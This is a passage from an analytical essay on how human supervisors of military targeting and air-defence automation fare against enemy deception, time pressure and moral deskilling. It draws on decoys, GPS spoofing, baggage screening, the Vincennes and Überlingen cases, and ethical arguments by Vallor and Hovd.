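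Hitting a decoy also doesn't prove that a pilot was fooled. Haun, who flew 28 combat missions over Kosovo, writes that pilots could hardly tell decoys from tanks at their usual altitude and often attacked both, because targets were scarce and bombs plentiful. A supervisor with only a few expensive missiles can't attack both so freely, so recognising decoys matters more in that job.

In Ukraine, decoys also seem to have misled the attacker about what it had hit. In 2022 a Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that wooden replicas of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. The United States had sent 16 launchers, and an American diplomat said Russia had claimed to hit more. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, by two American air-defence officers, reports a similar mismatch for Patriot. Russian officials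 claimed up to ten systems destroyed in 2025, but Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriot.

Some of these claims may have been propaganda, and the people who describe the decoys' success are on Ukraine's side or support it. But if Russian crews believed their own reports, they wasted a missile on each decoy and also came away thinking that a wrong identification had been right. Such false feedback would be worse for a crew than no feedback.

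### Deceiving image classifiers

Researchers can also design patterns that make image software overlook or mislabel an object. A supervisor may catch the error if the pattern is noticeable, since a strangely painted truck is itself a reason to look again. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) points out that patches made to fool software are often conspicuous to people, and that patterns developed in simulation may work poorly on real vehicles.

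Newer patterns are less conspicuous. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing that looked natural and still lowered detection rates across eight detectors. A trained observer might still notice the wearer, but a reviewer who has learned to look only where the software places a marker may never search the part of the image where the wearer appears. Levartovsky and Kopylov feared the same habit in endoscopists, but in weapons supervision an opponent could exploit it.

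The software's confidence rating may not help either. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that machine-learning models can be confidently wrong on data unlike their training data. It contrasts them with older systems such as Patriot, which follow written rules that engineers can trace after an accident. Written rules don't necessarily make errors harder to provoke, though. The Tornado met Patriot's criteria for a missile by accident, and an enemy who knew such criteria could try to meet or avoid them on purpose.

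### Why a good record becomes a weakness

Trust calibration means relying on a machine as much as its reliability justifies. A good record is normally sound evidence of reliability. If software has been right in 1,000 independent cases in a row, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, or 3 ÷ 1,000. But this calculation assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the first thousand. If an enemy has prepared that case, the record is nearly worthless as evidence, and after a thousand successes the crew is probably checking less carefully.

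Supervisors' knowledge of a machine's weak spots can also go out of date. Haun recalls that in Kosovo the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days before the Serbs adapted. Knowing where the software failed last month helps with fog, which will cause the same trouble next month, but it helps less against people who have changed their methods.

Telling supervisors to be more suspicious would cause other errors. On 11 May 1999 a drone spotted 20 Serbian vehicles moving into a large building. The next day Haun looked for similar buildings and found a long metal barn, with empty earthworks nearby and heavy vehicle tracks leading to its door. He and two Turkish jets bombed it, and for more than a decade he believed he had destroyed Serbian armour.

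In 2010 Haun visited the farm. The family told him that Serbian tanks had used the barn but left the day before the attack, and that the bombs had destroyed a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. The couple in the adjoining house escaped into the woods. None of Haun's clues was false, but because he expected the enemy to be hiding, he mistook a barn full of sheep for a tank shelter. He mentions a more infamous case, the Al Firdos bunker near Baghdad, which American aircraft bombed in February 1991. It served as an air-raid shelter at night, and hundreds of civilians died there.

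People can build the same suspicion into software. Frequent changes of phone and address were reportedly among the traits that raised a person's Lavender rating. A militant may make these changes to avoid surveillance, but a family may make them because it has fled its home. An aircraft that sends no friendly signal may likewise be an enemy in hiding or, like the Tornado, an ally with broken equipment. In signal detection terms, general suspicion shifts the criterion without improving sensitivity, so supervisors would miss fewer disguised enemies but attack more innocent people.

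### False satellite signals in the cockpit

Airline pilots now face deception too. Spoofing means broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that reported GPS spoofing incidents almost tripled between 2023 and 2025. Its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) names military bodies as the main source of deliberate interference. On 25 November 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) listed 43 air-traffic regions as the main ones affected in the previous week, including those around Ankara, Yangon and Warsaw.

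Jamming, which drowns out the real signal, is usually obvious to a crew because the equipment stops working. Spoofing is harder to notice. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) notes that no specific cockpit alert distinguishes the two. The pilots' federation IFALPA (2025) warns that the aircraft's systems can treat a false position as correct. The terrain alarm, which compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, may then sound a pull-up warning when the aircraft is safely at cruising height, or fail to sound near a mountain.

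Many pilots have responded by trusting the alarm less. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which drew on 950 participants from across the industry, found that false terrain alarms had become routine and that crews were reacting late. Some pilots had stopped reporting spoofing because they saw it all the time. In 2026 the president of IFALPA told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that the false warnings were "becoming normalized". This evidence comes from pilots' accounts rather than measurements of reaction times.

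Reporting figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Slides from a workshop held by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2026), show that pilots reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of detected interference events. But EASA lets airlines skip reports of jamming that had no effect on safety, so some of the unreported events didn't have to be reported.

An airline manager quoted in GPS Daily's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots* said that crews must obey the first terrain alarm even if they think it is false. If it sounds again and they have found no danger, they switch it off and rely on other systems. This procedure is sensible for a fault, but it would be dangerous against an enemy who wanted the aircraft to crash, because he could cause the false alarms himself.

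Spoofing seems to affect airliners without anyone intending to deceive their pilots. OPSGROUP found no case in which someone had directly targeted a civilian aircraft. The people who send the false signals therefore have little reason to study how airline crews respond or to adapt when crews get better at coping. These incidents are good evidence of how people behave when an instrument gives false readings, but they probably understate what a determined opponent could do to a missile crew.

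EASA's main advice to pilots is to check the aircraft's position by means that don't depend on satellites, such as ground radio beacons. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied had lost this skill most clearly. The loss hardly matters on ordinary flights, because the computer does the work, but when satellite signals are spoofed, pilots need the skill to detect the deception.

OPSGROUP warns that a spoofed airliner may stray into restricted airspace without its pilots knowing, and could be mistaken for an intruder and shot down. A missile crew could think the airliner is an enemy trying to deceive them, when its pilots are themselves victims of spoofing.

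### Baggage screeners

Airport baggage screeners search X-ray images for weapons that someone may have hidden on purpose, so their job resembles a reviewer's more than a radiologist's does. They often use software that marks possible explosives, but they begin to ignore it if it gives many false alarms. Huegli (2021) calls this the cry-wolf effect in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. In a simulated task with 122 professional screeners, one version of the software flagged 20% of harmless bags, and only 30% of its alarms were true. The screeners ignored about half of the true alarms for items that were hard to see.

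Software can also mislead by marking the wrong place. CASRA (2025), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study of such "miscues", in which the software marks a harmless part of a bag that contains a weapon elsewhere. The 115 professional screeners tested missed more knives when the software miscued them.

In both studies, the researchers arranged the bags, and no smuggler adapted to what the screeners did. A screener who is unsure can also have a colleague open the bag, but someone reviewing a target list can't look inside a house. The findings still matter for weapons because an enemy could produce both effects deliberately. If an enemy sent seven decoys for every three real missiles, and the software sounded an alarm for all of them, only 30% of the alarms would be true, the same share as in the screening experiment. A conspicuous decoy could also draw the software's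 marker, and the supervisor's eyes, away from a real launcher.

### Which findings on trust survive

Advice that depends on a machine's past performance is the least likely to carry over to a war with a capable enemy. Such advice includes telling supervisors how often the software is right, teaching them to rely on its confidence rating, and expecting them to learn its weak spots from experience. All three can work well in a clinic, where next year's growths will look much like this year's. They should also work better for a crew tracking airliners in peacetime than for one under attack.

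Findings about how people react to a machine are more robust, because an enemy doesn't change how human attention works. Pilots and baggage screeners both discount an alarm that is often false, and people who expect a marker tend to search less elsewhere. An officer should assume that weapon supervisors will do the same, although the size of the effect may differ.

Deception strengthens the case for independent checks. When Haun compared his reports with what villagers remembered at six strike sites, the accounts matched wherever he had seen the target directly. They differed only at the barn, where he had inferred the target. The sample was small, and all six sites were near main roads. He could not visit more remote sites in the areas where the Serbs had placed many of their decoys. A second source helps only if the same trick doesn't work on it. The same wooden launcher may look real on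 another camera, and a reviewer who sees only what the software has selected has no independent source.

Regular practice without the automation is therefore better justified in war than in the cockpit or the clinic, provided supervisors have other information to work from. An army that wants to know how well they use that information should have an opposing team choose the test cases, and should report those results separately from the average.

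## Measure the time available to intervene

An independent check takes time, which a supervisor may not have. A missile crew short of seconds and a reviewer short of minutes are both under time pressure, but they need different remedies. An officer can compare their situations with a simple budget:

spare time = time available − (time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act)

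If the result is negative, a person on the loop can't stop the system in practice, even if the controls allow it. A person in the loop must either approve without understanding or let the deadline pass.

### Seconds for a missile, minutes for a target list

For an incoming missile, the time available is its distance divided by its speed, minus the time an interceptor needs. Suppose a radar first detects a missile 30 kilometres away, and the interceptor must launch at least 20 seconds before the missile would arrive. The crew needs 5 seconds to notice the alarm, 30 to understand it by checking with another unit, 15 to decide and 5 to act.

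| | Missile at 300 metres per second | Missile at 900 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it arrives | 100 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Time available to the crew | 80 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Time the crew needs | 55 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Spare time | 25 seconds | −42 seconds |

The faster missile flies three times as fast but leaves the crew only one-sixth of the time, because the interceptor still needs 20 seconds. Training might save a few seconds on each step, but to meet a 13-second deadline the crew would have to drop the check with the other unit. Several air-defence systems in Bode and Watts's study allow 6 to 10 seconds, which is too short for any such check.

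For a reviewer, the time available is the working time in a shift divided by the number of cases. A reviewer with six hours of working time and a quota of 60 targets has six minutes for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the reviewer can do 24 a day, and the unit needs three people to meet the quota.

A commander can give the reviewer more time by lowering the quota or adding staff, but can't slow down a missile. The reviewer can also spend less time on clear cases and more on doubtful ones. If a clear case takes three minutes and a doubtful one takes 30, six doubtful cases still fit into the day. Time may not have limited the officer who told Abraham he spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, since 60 such checks take only 20 minutes.

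The time an endoscopist has to intervene is more like the reviewer's, since a second look at something odd only lengthens the examination. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell without a deadline of a few seconds, so their results provide little evidence about how a missile crew performs in its last half-minute.

### Why pilots must obey a collision alert

Airline pilots have only seconds to act when two aircraft are about to collide. Large aircraft carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, issues an order to climb or descend. When both aircraft have one, the two systems coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend.

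On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154M collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people (German accident bureau BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). According to the journalist David Learmount, an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly, and they began descending. Their collision-avoidance system then issued a command to climb. The BFU's chart of the last minute records one crew member remarking that it said "climb", and another that the controller was guiding them down.

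The Tupolev crew kept descending and later ignored a second, more urgent instruction to climb. The 757's crew had immediately followed their own system's instruction to descend, so both aircraft went down towards the same point.

The Tupolev's pilots had no clear rule to follow. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, investigators found that international regulations on these alerts were ambiguous and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. They also reasoned that the system's design allows only one response to an alert, which is to follow it.

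Under the current European wording, in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with air traffic control instructions, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO gives stall and ground-proximity warnings precedence over these advisories, and cautions that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that caused the alert. Under the Authority's *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot in command still has a legal duty to do whatever will best avert a collision.

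Aviation has therefore deliberately removed most of the pilot's discretion in this case, but not in every case. Airbus aircraft block control movements that would take them outside safe limits, whereas Boeing's let the pilot override such limits, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita explain in their report for the think tank CSET. Both makers have good safety records.

The rule that pilots obey collision alerts works because the two aircraft coordinate and because obeying a false alert usually leads only to an unnecessary climb or descent. A missile crew that obeys a false alert may kill an allied pilot, and an enemy may have caused the alert. A crew that holds fire by rule also runs a serious risk if the missile is real. The success of the aviation rule therefore doesn't justify an order to fire whenever the software recommends it.

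### What the Vincennes crew did with seven minutes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) uses testimony and the data tapes of the ship's Aegis system to reconstruct what followed.

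| Minutes after detection | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | Just after take-off | Marked the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 3 | 34 | About 6,200 feet | Reported a military identification code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 4 | 28 | About 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
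| 5 | 20 | About 10,000 feet | Held fire and kept sending radio warnings |
| 6 | 15 | About 11,000 feet | Began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 7 | 10 | About 12,950 feet | Fired two missiles |

The captain, William Rogers, had much less than seven minutes, because he learned of the possible threat only about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that equipment fell over in the control room. George Crist, the general in charge of US Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. The first report of falling altitude came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision.

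Writers have drawn opposite lessons from this case. Kania (2018) writes in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it. Kahn and colleagues write in their West Point study that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected its output.

The official record contradicts part of each account. William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. A sailor identified the airliner as an F-14 after seeing a military code on a separate display. He had left that display pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis recorded only the airliner's civilian code, which military aircraft can also send.

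The evidence on altitude clearly supports the second account. The airliner climbed throughout, and the tapes show that the crew's consoles had the correct figures. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

But "rejected" overstates what the crew did. Rogers's main adviser on air threats passed on a sailor's shouted reports of a descent without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown they were wrong. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The officers trusted their colleagues too much, but there is little sign that they distrusted Aegis, so the case is a weak example of algorithm aversion.

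The clearest case of too much trust in Aegis happened on another ship. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history written for the US Navy, describes how the captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged the same aircraft to be an airliner but didn't pass this on, because he assumed that the Vincennes, with Aegis, had a better picture. His job was easier, since the airliner was not flying towards his ship.

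### Why a sailor reported a descent

The investigators suggested that the sailor had misread distance as altitude, or that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted his perception. Cox's explanation is that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet that was descending far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, someone accurately described that jet instead of the airliner.

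The investigators ruled out a mix-up of this general kind, but only one in which two aircraft shared the airliner's new number. According to their timeline, a crew member called up the old number and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although Aegis had recorded about 385. This evidence supports Cox's explanation but doesn't prove it.

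The display made either mistake harder to catch. In *Machine Failing*, Ding reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in combat on ships with similar systems, had pushed for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The developers left it out, so operators had to work this out in their heads or on paper by comparing readings from different moments. This added seconds to the "understand" step of every decision.

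But lack of time doesn't fully explain the error. The adviser had at least 20 seconds, and a glance at the console takes only a few. Crist censured him for not checking. Crowe disagreed, arguing that officers in battle can't double-check every report, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure. Crist and Crowe may both be right, because a crew can have time for one decisive check and still fail to make it if nobody is specifically assigned to it.

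Rogers had also given up some of his time earlier. Cox writes that he took the ship towards the gunboats at full speed and into Iranian waters, a fact the Navy at first withheld from the public. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, so if the ship had stayed ten nautical miles farther away, the crew would have had roughly 95 more seconds.

### Hurried people don't always lean on the machine

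The Tupolev's pilots and the officers on the Vincennes had little time, and both followed a human voice when a machine in front of them had better information. Two disasters can't show how often this happens, but they count against a simple rule that time pressure causes automation bias. That rule seems plausible because following automated advice is faster than checking it.

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey tested the expectation in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022). In two laboratory experiments, people searched X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, and others had an automated aid of high or low reliability.

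When the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, the shorter time limit hurt performance as much with the aid as without it. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit hurt only people who worked without the aid. Time pressure did not improve overall results in either experiment, though it could have if it had led people to follow the highly reliable aid. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

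Overall accuracy is an indirect measure of reliance, because someone who follows more good advice may also follow more bad advice. The participants also had no weapon to fire and no fear of being hit. The order of the steps mattered, and that result is more useful to an officer. A reviewer who forms a judgment before seeing the software's rating may cope better with a short deadline, although a missile crew usually learns of a threat from the software.

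### Maven in the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System is American software that combines data from many sources and helps staff find and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite press reports that US Central Command used it in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They call such software a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

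They also describe an earlier case in which about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both groups handled the same number of targets, the human time per target fell by about 99%.

This doesn't necessarily mean people checked targets less carefully. If most of the 2,000 had been copying data between systems, the software could have saved their time without shortening anyone's review. But if many had been comparing sources, it may have removed checks that caught mistakes. The published figures cover how fast information moved and how many people were involved, but not how long anyone spent on a target or how many proposals they rejected.

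A force can attack targets at a high pace and still review each one carefully if enough people work in parallel. If it attacks 1,000 targets in a day and spends 15 minutes reviewing each, it needs 250 hours of work, or about 42 reviewers working six hours each. An assessment of a fast campaign should therefore consider how many reviewers it had, as well as how quickly commanders received their information.

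### Move decisions to before the trigger pull

In a 2018 report for CNA, an American research organisation, Larry Lewis argues that debates about autonomous weapons focus too narrowly on the person who pulls the trigger. People make mistakes at that moment even without automation. He reports that misidentification caused about half of all civilian casualties from US operations in Afghanistan. In 2011, for example, American soldiers who had faced daily attacks for a week mistook four figures on a ridge for fighters. They were girls cutting grass with sickles. The resulting attack killed one girl and wounded four.

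Lewis recommends making as many decisions as possible when people are not in a hurry. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan paid more attention to civilians when planning operations. It placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for bombs, and studied normal daily life in an area. Lewis writes that the force then caused fewer civilian casualties, without apparent harm to its missions. He had worked on some of the studies behind this conclusion, and other things about the war were changing too, so the evidence is only suggestive.

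People could also have exercised control earlier in the 2003 incident in which a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18. Lewis notes that planners had not set aside flight corridors for aircraft returning to base. Such corridors would have helped the battery's crew quickly recognise friendly aircraft, leaving more time for their other tasks.

But more time doesn't guarantee a better decision. In February 2010 the crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. Image analysts told the crew that children were present, but the crew didn't pass this on to the troops who made the decision. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. Lewis also cites a study from Afghanistan in which the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times higher for drones than for manned aircraft, although drones can usually watch for longer.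 He blames complicated command arrangements and poor sharing of information.

The information behind early decisions can also go out of date, as the intelligence on the school in Minab reportedly had. The ICRC, which also supports control at earlier stages, thinks a person will probably still need to control the final step. A force therefore needs both careful preparation and someone who can stop the attack when the facts change.

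An officer should therefore match civilian evidence to the stage of the work, even within one job. Research on collision alerts is relevant to an air-defence crew's last seconds, when the crew has little time to do more than carry out a prepared response. In the hours before an alarm, a bored crew can lose track of nearby aircraft. The better comparison for those hours is with the pilots studied by Casner and colleagues, who had time to follow their route on a chart but stopped doing so.

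## Ask what changes when the decision is to kill

Pilots, doctors and weapon supervisors all make decisions that lives depend on. But a death may be the intended result of a weapon supervisor's work, whereas for a pilot or doctor it means that the work has failed.

The people at risk also have a different interest in the system. Passengers want the autopilot to work, and the pilot who supervises it is in the same aircraft. A patient wants the endoscopist to find every growth, has agreed to the examination, and can go to another doctor. An enemy fighter wants the weapon to fail. A civilian whom the software has mistaken for a fighter needs the supervisor to notice the error, but usually doesn't know that anyone is considering an attack.

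The contrast with cockpits and clinics is weakest in air defence. A crew that shoots down a missile kills nobody and protects people on its own side, much as a pilot protects passengers, although it may kill people if it mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Someone who reviews lists of suspected militants is almost always deciding whether to approve a killing.

Supervising lethal weapons calls for the restraint to hold back from an attack for a moral reason, even when the software recommends the attack and the rules allow it. The pilots and endoscopists in the deskilling studies did not have to show any similar restraint.

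### Vallor's argument that restraint needs practice

Vallor (2013) makes an influential argument in *The Future of Military Virtue* that automation could erode this ability. It starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by repetition. Someone becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first copying an honest person, and gradually learns whom to tell, when and how much. Vallor calls this practical knowledge "moral skill". People need it to behave well reliably, though having it doesn't guarantee that they will.

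Soldiers practise the moral skills of war by deciding whom to attack, when, and with how much force. If machines make those decisions, soldiers lose the practice.

Keeping a person on the loop may not restore moral skill. Approving or vetoing a machine's choice takes a narrower set of skills than making the choice, and the supervisor may have only a fraction of a second to decide, or may be watching dozens of machines at once. Vallor also argues that a person is fit to overrule a decision only after making many decisions of the same kind and learning from the mistakes. Once the machine makes them all, new supervisors can't gain that experience.

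Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, that machines, which feel no anger or fear, might make better choices than soldiers. She thinks the loss of soldiers' moral skill would still matter. Ideals such as honour and compassion separate soldiers from mercenaries, help them live with what they have done, and leave enough trust between enemies for a real peace. And if nobody in the chain of command has moral skill, good rules won't prevent a disaster, because nobody will know how to apply them.

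The argument is most convincing for a crew with ten seconds to act. It is weaker for a reviewer who has 15 minutes per target and must write down reasons, because that reviewer still practises much of the judgment. It also depends on soldiers having had useful practice before automation, which is doubtful where engagements are rare or their outcomes stay unknown. Vallor herself says that whether a given technology deskills its users is an empirical question, and she offers no measurements of soldiers.

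Her preferred remedy is to automate only the tasks that people consistently do very badly and leave the rest to soldiers. She also suggests software that points out morally important features of a battlefield, or shows soldiers how well their habits match their ideals. She doubts that the moral stakes in simulators are high enough for soldiers to develop real virtue.

If simulators don't work, people have to stay in practice by making real decisions, which can lead to more mistaken attacks. Suppose software wrongly approves 2 attacks in 100 and people wrongly approve 5. An army that leaves all of 1,000 decisions to the software makes 20 mistakes. If it keeps 100 of those decisions for people, it makes 23. The three extra attacks hit the wrong people, who never consented to being used for practice. Hospitals also let trainees learn on patients, but the patients have consented and a senior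 doctor can step in. Where people judge better than the software, keeping some decisions for them saves lives.

### Hovd's answer: the institution loses the ability

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues that Vallor's case works only if military virtue is unrelated to ordinary courage or compassion. If it is related, a decent person already has most of what the job requires and only has to learn how to apply it. Hovd rejects a separate military virtue because it would leave civilians no basis for judging what their armed forces do, and because the average soldier sees far too little combat for it to form their character.

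His example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot whom Vallor has also praised. In March 1968, US soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in and around the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Thompson landed his helicopter between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers. Hovd sees a likely source of Thompson's courage in his upbringing in a religious family that valued integrity and condemned the racism around it.

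Vallor doesn't need as strong a claim as Hovd attributes to her, though. She could accept that courage is the same everywhere and still hold that some military judgments take practice. A decent civilian knows that soldiers must not shoot villagers, but not whether ten expected deaths are too many for one rocket launcher. Thompson needed extraordinary courage to stop the killing at My Lai, but he didn't need fine judgment to see that it was wrong. He also saw the bodies and the fleeing villagers, whereas a reviewer with the same character who sees only a name and a rating may have nothing to prompt them to intervene.

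In Hovd's own theory, moral ability depends partly on the institution. He compares it to basketball. When the professional league widened the area near the basket to limit dominant players, tall players were as good as before, but their height gave them less of an advantage. Soldiers can likewise keep their character and training while a new technology changes what good conduct requires of them.

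In Hovd's main example, drones cut the training, money and political risk that an air strike required, so the United States could carry out many more. Government lawyers defended the strikes by arguing that the technology itself broke no law. He replies that this ignores scale. People who live under armed drones for years suffer a harm that examining a single strike doesn't reveal, and no operator has the overview to notice it. He therefore expects the loss to show up among military leaders sooner than among operators.

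If Hovd is right, testing supervisors one by one would miss the problem. An officer would instead have to check whether anyone is responsible for judging the combined effect of many strikes, and whether that person has the information and authority to stop them. The reported cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams could weaken the ability to judge and stop such strikes even if no reviewer became less skilled. Like Vallor, he supports his claim with argument and examples rather than measurements.

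### Whether "deskilling" is the right word

*Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, in the Journal of Military Ethics, questions whether deskilling is a suitable concept here. It also argues that the debate confuses "warriors" with "soldiers" and relies on a speculative picture of autonomous weapons.

The last objection is strong against predictions about robot armies but weaker against concerns about target-list software, which armed forces already use. The distinction between warriors and soldiers matters because the words suggest different ideals. Remote supervision removes most occasions for a warrior's personal bravery in combat, but a supervisor at a desk can still practise a soldier's disciplined service under law.

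The doubt about the concept of deskilling itself is the most serious for anyone who wants to measure a loss. The word comes from studies of industrial work. Hovd notes that the sociologist Harry Braverman, whose 1974 book shaped the debate, was mainly describing how workers lost control over production to managers. Inspectors can also measure what a machinist makes, but there is no agreed measure of how well soldiers exercised restraint before automation, so a claim that they now do it worse lacks a baseline.

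### What detection rates can't show about restraint

In 2004 Paul Scharre was in a US Army sniper team near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A girl of five or six walked past with some goats, and the team realised that she was spotting for Taliban fighters. As Hovd retells it, she was technically a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her. A test that scored the team on the share of lawful targets it engaged would have counted not shooting her as an error.

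An endoscopist's detection rate has the same limitation. Finding a growth always counts as a success, so a doctor can never improve the rate by holding back. Medicine does require restraint, such as when a surgeon decides not to operate on a frail patient, but the Polish study didn't measure it. We learn even less about restraint from hand-flying tests, because a pilot has no moral reason to depart from the assigned altitude.

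We can still learn something from these studies about what comes before restraint, since a supervisor has to notice a child on the screen before he can decide to spare her. A reviewer who looks only at the software's markers may never see her. But a reviewer can also see her clearly and approve the strike anyway, and no detection test would measure that.

A detection score can mislead. A reviewer who has become careless may overlook targets and so approve fewer attacks, which looks like restraint in the records.

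### Cadets who took moral advice from a robot

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested a moral choice directly. Their 62 US military cadets, with an average age of 19, spent three months in a realistic command exercise with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. For 41 of them the assistant was a humanoid robot, and for the other 21 it was a person. Afterwards each cadet chose one of five outcomes for an imaginary war:

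| Option | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|
| Sacrifice all soldiers, save all civilians | 6 million |
| Sacrifice most soldiers, save most civilians | 6 million |
| Sacrifice some of each | 5 million |
| Sacrifice most civilians, save most soldiers | 5 million |
| Sacrifice all civilians, save all soldiers | 4 million |

The assistant then recommended in writing that the cadet minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, and the cadet answered again. Next, the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet answered a third time.

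After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer. The rate was almost the same with the robot (20 of 41) as with the person (10 of 21). Of the 30 who changed, 28 (93%) changed again after the second recommendation.

Tossell and colleagues call this second change a "moral rebound", in which people return to their own values. But the second recommendation also pushed the cadets in that direction. By the end, 19 favoured civilians more than they had at the start, and only one favoured them less. A return to their own values would not have carried them past their starting point, so the second recommendation probably moved some of them too.

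Every cadet got the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice, so some may have changed their answer because they were asked repeatedly. The groups were also small, so a real difference of about 25 percentage points between robot and human advisers, in either direction, would still fit the data. The scenario was imaginary and involved millions of deaths, which makes it very different from a decision to approve an attack on one house.

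The study also did not measure the cadets' moral judgment before the three months began, so while it shows how readily advice sways a moral choice, it can't show whether working with a machine weakens moral skill.

In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff similarly found that advice from AI and from people had comparable influence across nine moral dilemmas. But advice to respect a moral rule reliably influenced people, while advice to sacrifice a few for the greater good had little effect. Supervisors may therefore not accept more civilian deaths as readily as Tossell's cadets did.

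### When it is right to defer to a machine

The cadets' written reasons suggest that they thought about the robot and the human adviser differently, even if they followed both equally often. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others thought the robot was useful for intelligence but not for advice. None of the cadets with a human adviser questioned whether he could reason morally, although one called him an idiot and another couldn't remember who he was.

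Tossell and colleagues distinguish relying on an adviser's knowledge from adopting its values. Deferring to a machine on facts can be a moral duty if the machine is more accurate. The officer on the Vincennes who ignored the altitude on his console should have trusted it. But no test can show that a machine is right about how many civilian deaths are acceptable, so people don't have the same reason to trust it on that question. Even on facts, people may defer without good reason. In the simulated drone strikes of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, they deferred to a machine whose feedback was random.

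A recommendation to attack usually combines a factual estimate with a moral judgment. It may rely on an estimate that a man is a fighter and a limit on civilian deaths that a commander set weeks earlier. A supervisor who sees only "attack recommended" may not realize he is also accepting someone's moral judgment. If the display showed the two separately, he could trust the estimate and still object to the limit.

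### How responsible soldiers feel

People may also act differently if they don't feel that an outcome is their doing. Psychologists call the feeling of causing something through one's own action the sense of agency. To measure it indirectly, they have people press a key that triggers a tone a fraction of a second later, then ask how long the gap was. People judge the gap to be shorter when they acted freely, so researchers interpret longer estimates as a weaker sense of agency.

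*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) used this method in Belgium. Participants could give another volunteer a painful electric shock for money, either by free choice or on an experimenter's orders. Halfway through, the two swapped places. Civilian students had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. First-year officer cadets' sense of agency hardly differed between the two conditions, because it was already weak when they chose freely.

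A second experiment compared 28 first-year cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training. The privates' results resembled those of the first-year cadets, while the senior cadets' results resembled those of civilians. Caspar and colleagues suggest that regularly following orders makes free choices feel like obedience, and that training officers to answer for their decisions can reverse this.

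The experiment compared different people at one point in time, so it cannot establish that training caused the difference, though that would be encouraging for anyone who trains supervisors. The privates also had less education than the senior cadets, and the senior cadets' sense of agency when choosing freely was not significantly stronger than the first-years'. Selection seems less likely to explain the difference, because the first-year cadets who later dropped out had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed. Almost nobody disobeyed an order, so the researchers could not test whether people with a stronger sense of agency are more willing to refuse.

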